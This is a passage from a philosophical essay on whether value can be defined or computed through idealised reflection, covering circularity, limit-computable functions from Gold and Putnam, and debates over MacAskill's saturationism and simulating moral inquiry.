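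We could instead let people reflect in whatever way they prefer. But people may be as divided about methods as about anything else. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* also points out that many people may be caught up in status games that make them want to freeze their moral views. If we followed their wishes, they would not reflect at all. Most of us would say that these people are making a mistake, but if we act on that judgment, we are no longer basing the method on their actual wishes.

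Another proposal is to use the method that people would choose after ideal reflection. As a computer program, this would be "to find the right method, first run the right method", which calls itself forever without printing anything. We could instead accept any method that approves of itself, but brainwashing can pass that test, because a person brainwashed into loving paperclips may be grateful for it. Yudkowsky made the same point about a definition that appeals to its own result, writing that it "either doesn't halt, or outputs anything." He concluded that the definition must start from something already given, and that people can challenge the choice of starting point on moral grounds.

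Hume faces a version of this circle. If good judges are those who admire good works, and good works are those that good judges admire, the definition is uninformative. Defenders reply that we can recognise his judges' qualities outside the arts. The key in the barrel proved that Sancho's relatives had sensitive palates, but not that a taste of iron makes wine worse, and a delicate taste may need to pick out the differences relevant to beauty. Evers suggests that a work's genre and purpose might determine which differences are relevant.

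A programmer can always avoid the circularity by describing the judges in plain psychological terms. She then has to defend her description, since we can ask whether what these judges admire is beautiful, just as Moore asked whether what we desire to desire is good. The definition can still be useful. The makers of early thermometers first relied on their own sense of warm and cold, then used the instruments to correct that sense. Similarly, we might start with rough ideas about good judgment, let the people who fit them improve the description, and repeat. Whether this works depends on whether the revisions converge.

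Carlsmith suggests a person's idealised selves may agree on enough for many purposes. None of his own plausible idealised selves wants to spend its life eating bricks, so that would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagree about much else. But he thinks people sometimes create their values by choosing, instead of discovering them. Even if every method of reflection led to the same final self, he could still reject that self's authority. A realist would answer that he could be wrong to reject it.

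### Answers that settle without notice

In 1965 E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently described a kind of computation in which a program can revise its answers. A function is computable in the limit if some program prints a series of guesses for each input, changes its guess only finitely many times, and settles on the correct answer. The program doesn't have to indicate when it has made its last change.

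The halting problem is computable in this weaker sense. Given a program p, we run it one step at a time and print "never halts" after each step until p halts, when we switch to "halts". The guess changes at most once, and for every p it ends up correct. But if p is still running after a trillion steps, nobody can tell from the guesses whether the current answer is final, because p may count to two trillion and stop. If we had a method that could always detect when the guess was final, we could wait until then and read off the answer. That would solve the halting problem with an ordinary program, which Turing proved impossible.

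The method also has limits. No program can determine, even in the limit, which programs halt on every possible input. There are infinitely many inputs to check, so a run of successes never rules out a later failure. Gold and Putnam's kind of program can decide exactly the sets that an ordinary program could decide with Turing's halting oracle.

Moral inquiry might work the same way. People would revise their verdict on each question a finite number of times and end on the correct one, without ever being entitled to say the inquiry was over. This picture fits the humility of people who expect their descendants to correct them. Many societies accepted slavery for thousands of years, so even a very stable verdict need not be the last.

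For this to work, each question must have a definite answer, and the inquiry must eventually settle on it. If neither verdict on a strange new photograph is correct yet, the guesses have no correct answer to reach. People might still settle on a verdict, but only by making a decision that lasted. Inquiry could also converge on an error, as a program would if it switched its guess to "halts" too early and never changed back.

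Those who define value as the result of reflection need the reflection only to converge, because its final verdict is correct by definition. If a program can simulate the reflection and print a verdict after a fixed number of steps, as in Christiano's proposal, value defined this way is computable in the ordinary sense. If the reflection has no time limit but always settles on a verdict, value is at least computable in the limit. The programmer would still need a reason to think this was the right definition of value.

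If the verdicts swing back and forth forever, the definition gives no answer. We could add a rule that such questions have no correct verdict, but we might never find out which questions those are. Even in the limit, no program can determine for every possible process of reflection whether it will settle.

In 1967 Gold applied the idea to language learning. A learner hears one sentence after another and revises its guess about which language they come from. Gold counted the learner as successful only if it settled on the right language whatever order the sentences came in. Clara would fail a test of this kind because, although she always settles, what she settles on depends on the order in which she reads the essays.

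A verdict that is correct in the limit may also come too late. The robot in the railway story could treat the switch as safe until it found an input that put workers in danger, and it would change its verdict at most once. But it has to decide now whether to release the villain, and if it discovers its mistake after she has gone, it may not be able to save anyone.

### Should we compute the process?

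In 2026 the dispute returned in an argument about how to compare possible futures. The philosopher William MacAskill was troubled by the view that the best future contains as much wellbeing as possible, because it seems to imply that we should make endless copies of whichever life scores highest. He proposed "saturationism", on which further copies of similar lives add less and less value. For example, if the first copy of a life is worth 8 and each further copy is worth half as much as the one before, three copies are worth 14, and no number of copies can reach 16. Three very different lives worth 8, 7 and 7 would add up to 22.

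Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole method. MacAskill's formula needs a map of how similar different kinds of experience are, and he admits he adjusted it to fit moral intuitions. According to the essay, a theorist can't derive the best future from such a formula, because people find out what is worth wanting by living. The essay cites John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living" and Karl Popper's argument that we can't anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. It also raises a difficulty that MacAskill acknowledges. If suffering saturates too, a billion tortured lives could count for as much as a trillion, but if it doesn't, tiny chances of enormous suffering dominate every decision.

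One reader asked below the essay whether this was an objection to theorising as such. The Cosmos Institute author replied that people may argue for a vision of the future, but he objected to writing one's preferences into a formula and then "presenting the output as if it was derived rather than chosen". This is a good warning, and it applies to the society's weights for craft and originality as much as to MacAskill's map. But it is about honesty in presenting a formula, and a chosen function may still rank futures correctly. MacAskill also says openly that he chose his.

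Another reader agreed that nobody can compute the best future, but asked whether we should "compute the process by which people discover it". Christiano proposes a version of this. Popper's argument doesn't rule it out, because the argument shows that nobody can have future knowledge before somebody has done the work of finding it. A program that simulated the inquiry would do that work earlier than people otherwise would.

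The essay's author could give a stronger reply. If people learn what is worth wanting only by living, the simulation has to contain people who live, and some of their experiments will go badly. If these simulated people can suffer, running the program would cause them the kind of harm it was meant to help us avoid. If their lives also partly create what is worth wanting, as the essay claims, two runs that differ only in who meets whom could end with different values, with neither result being wrong.
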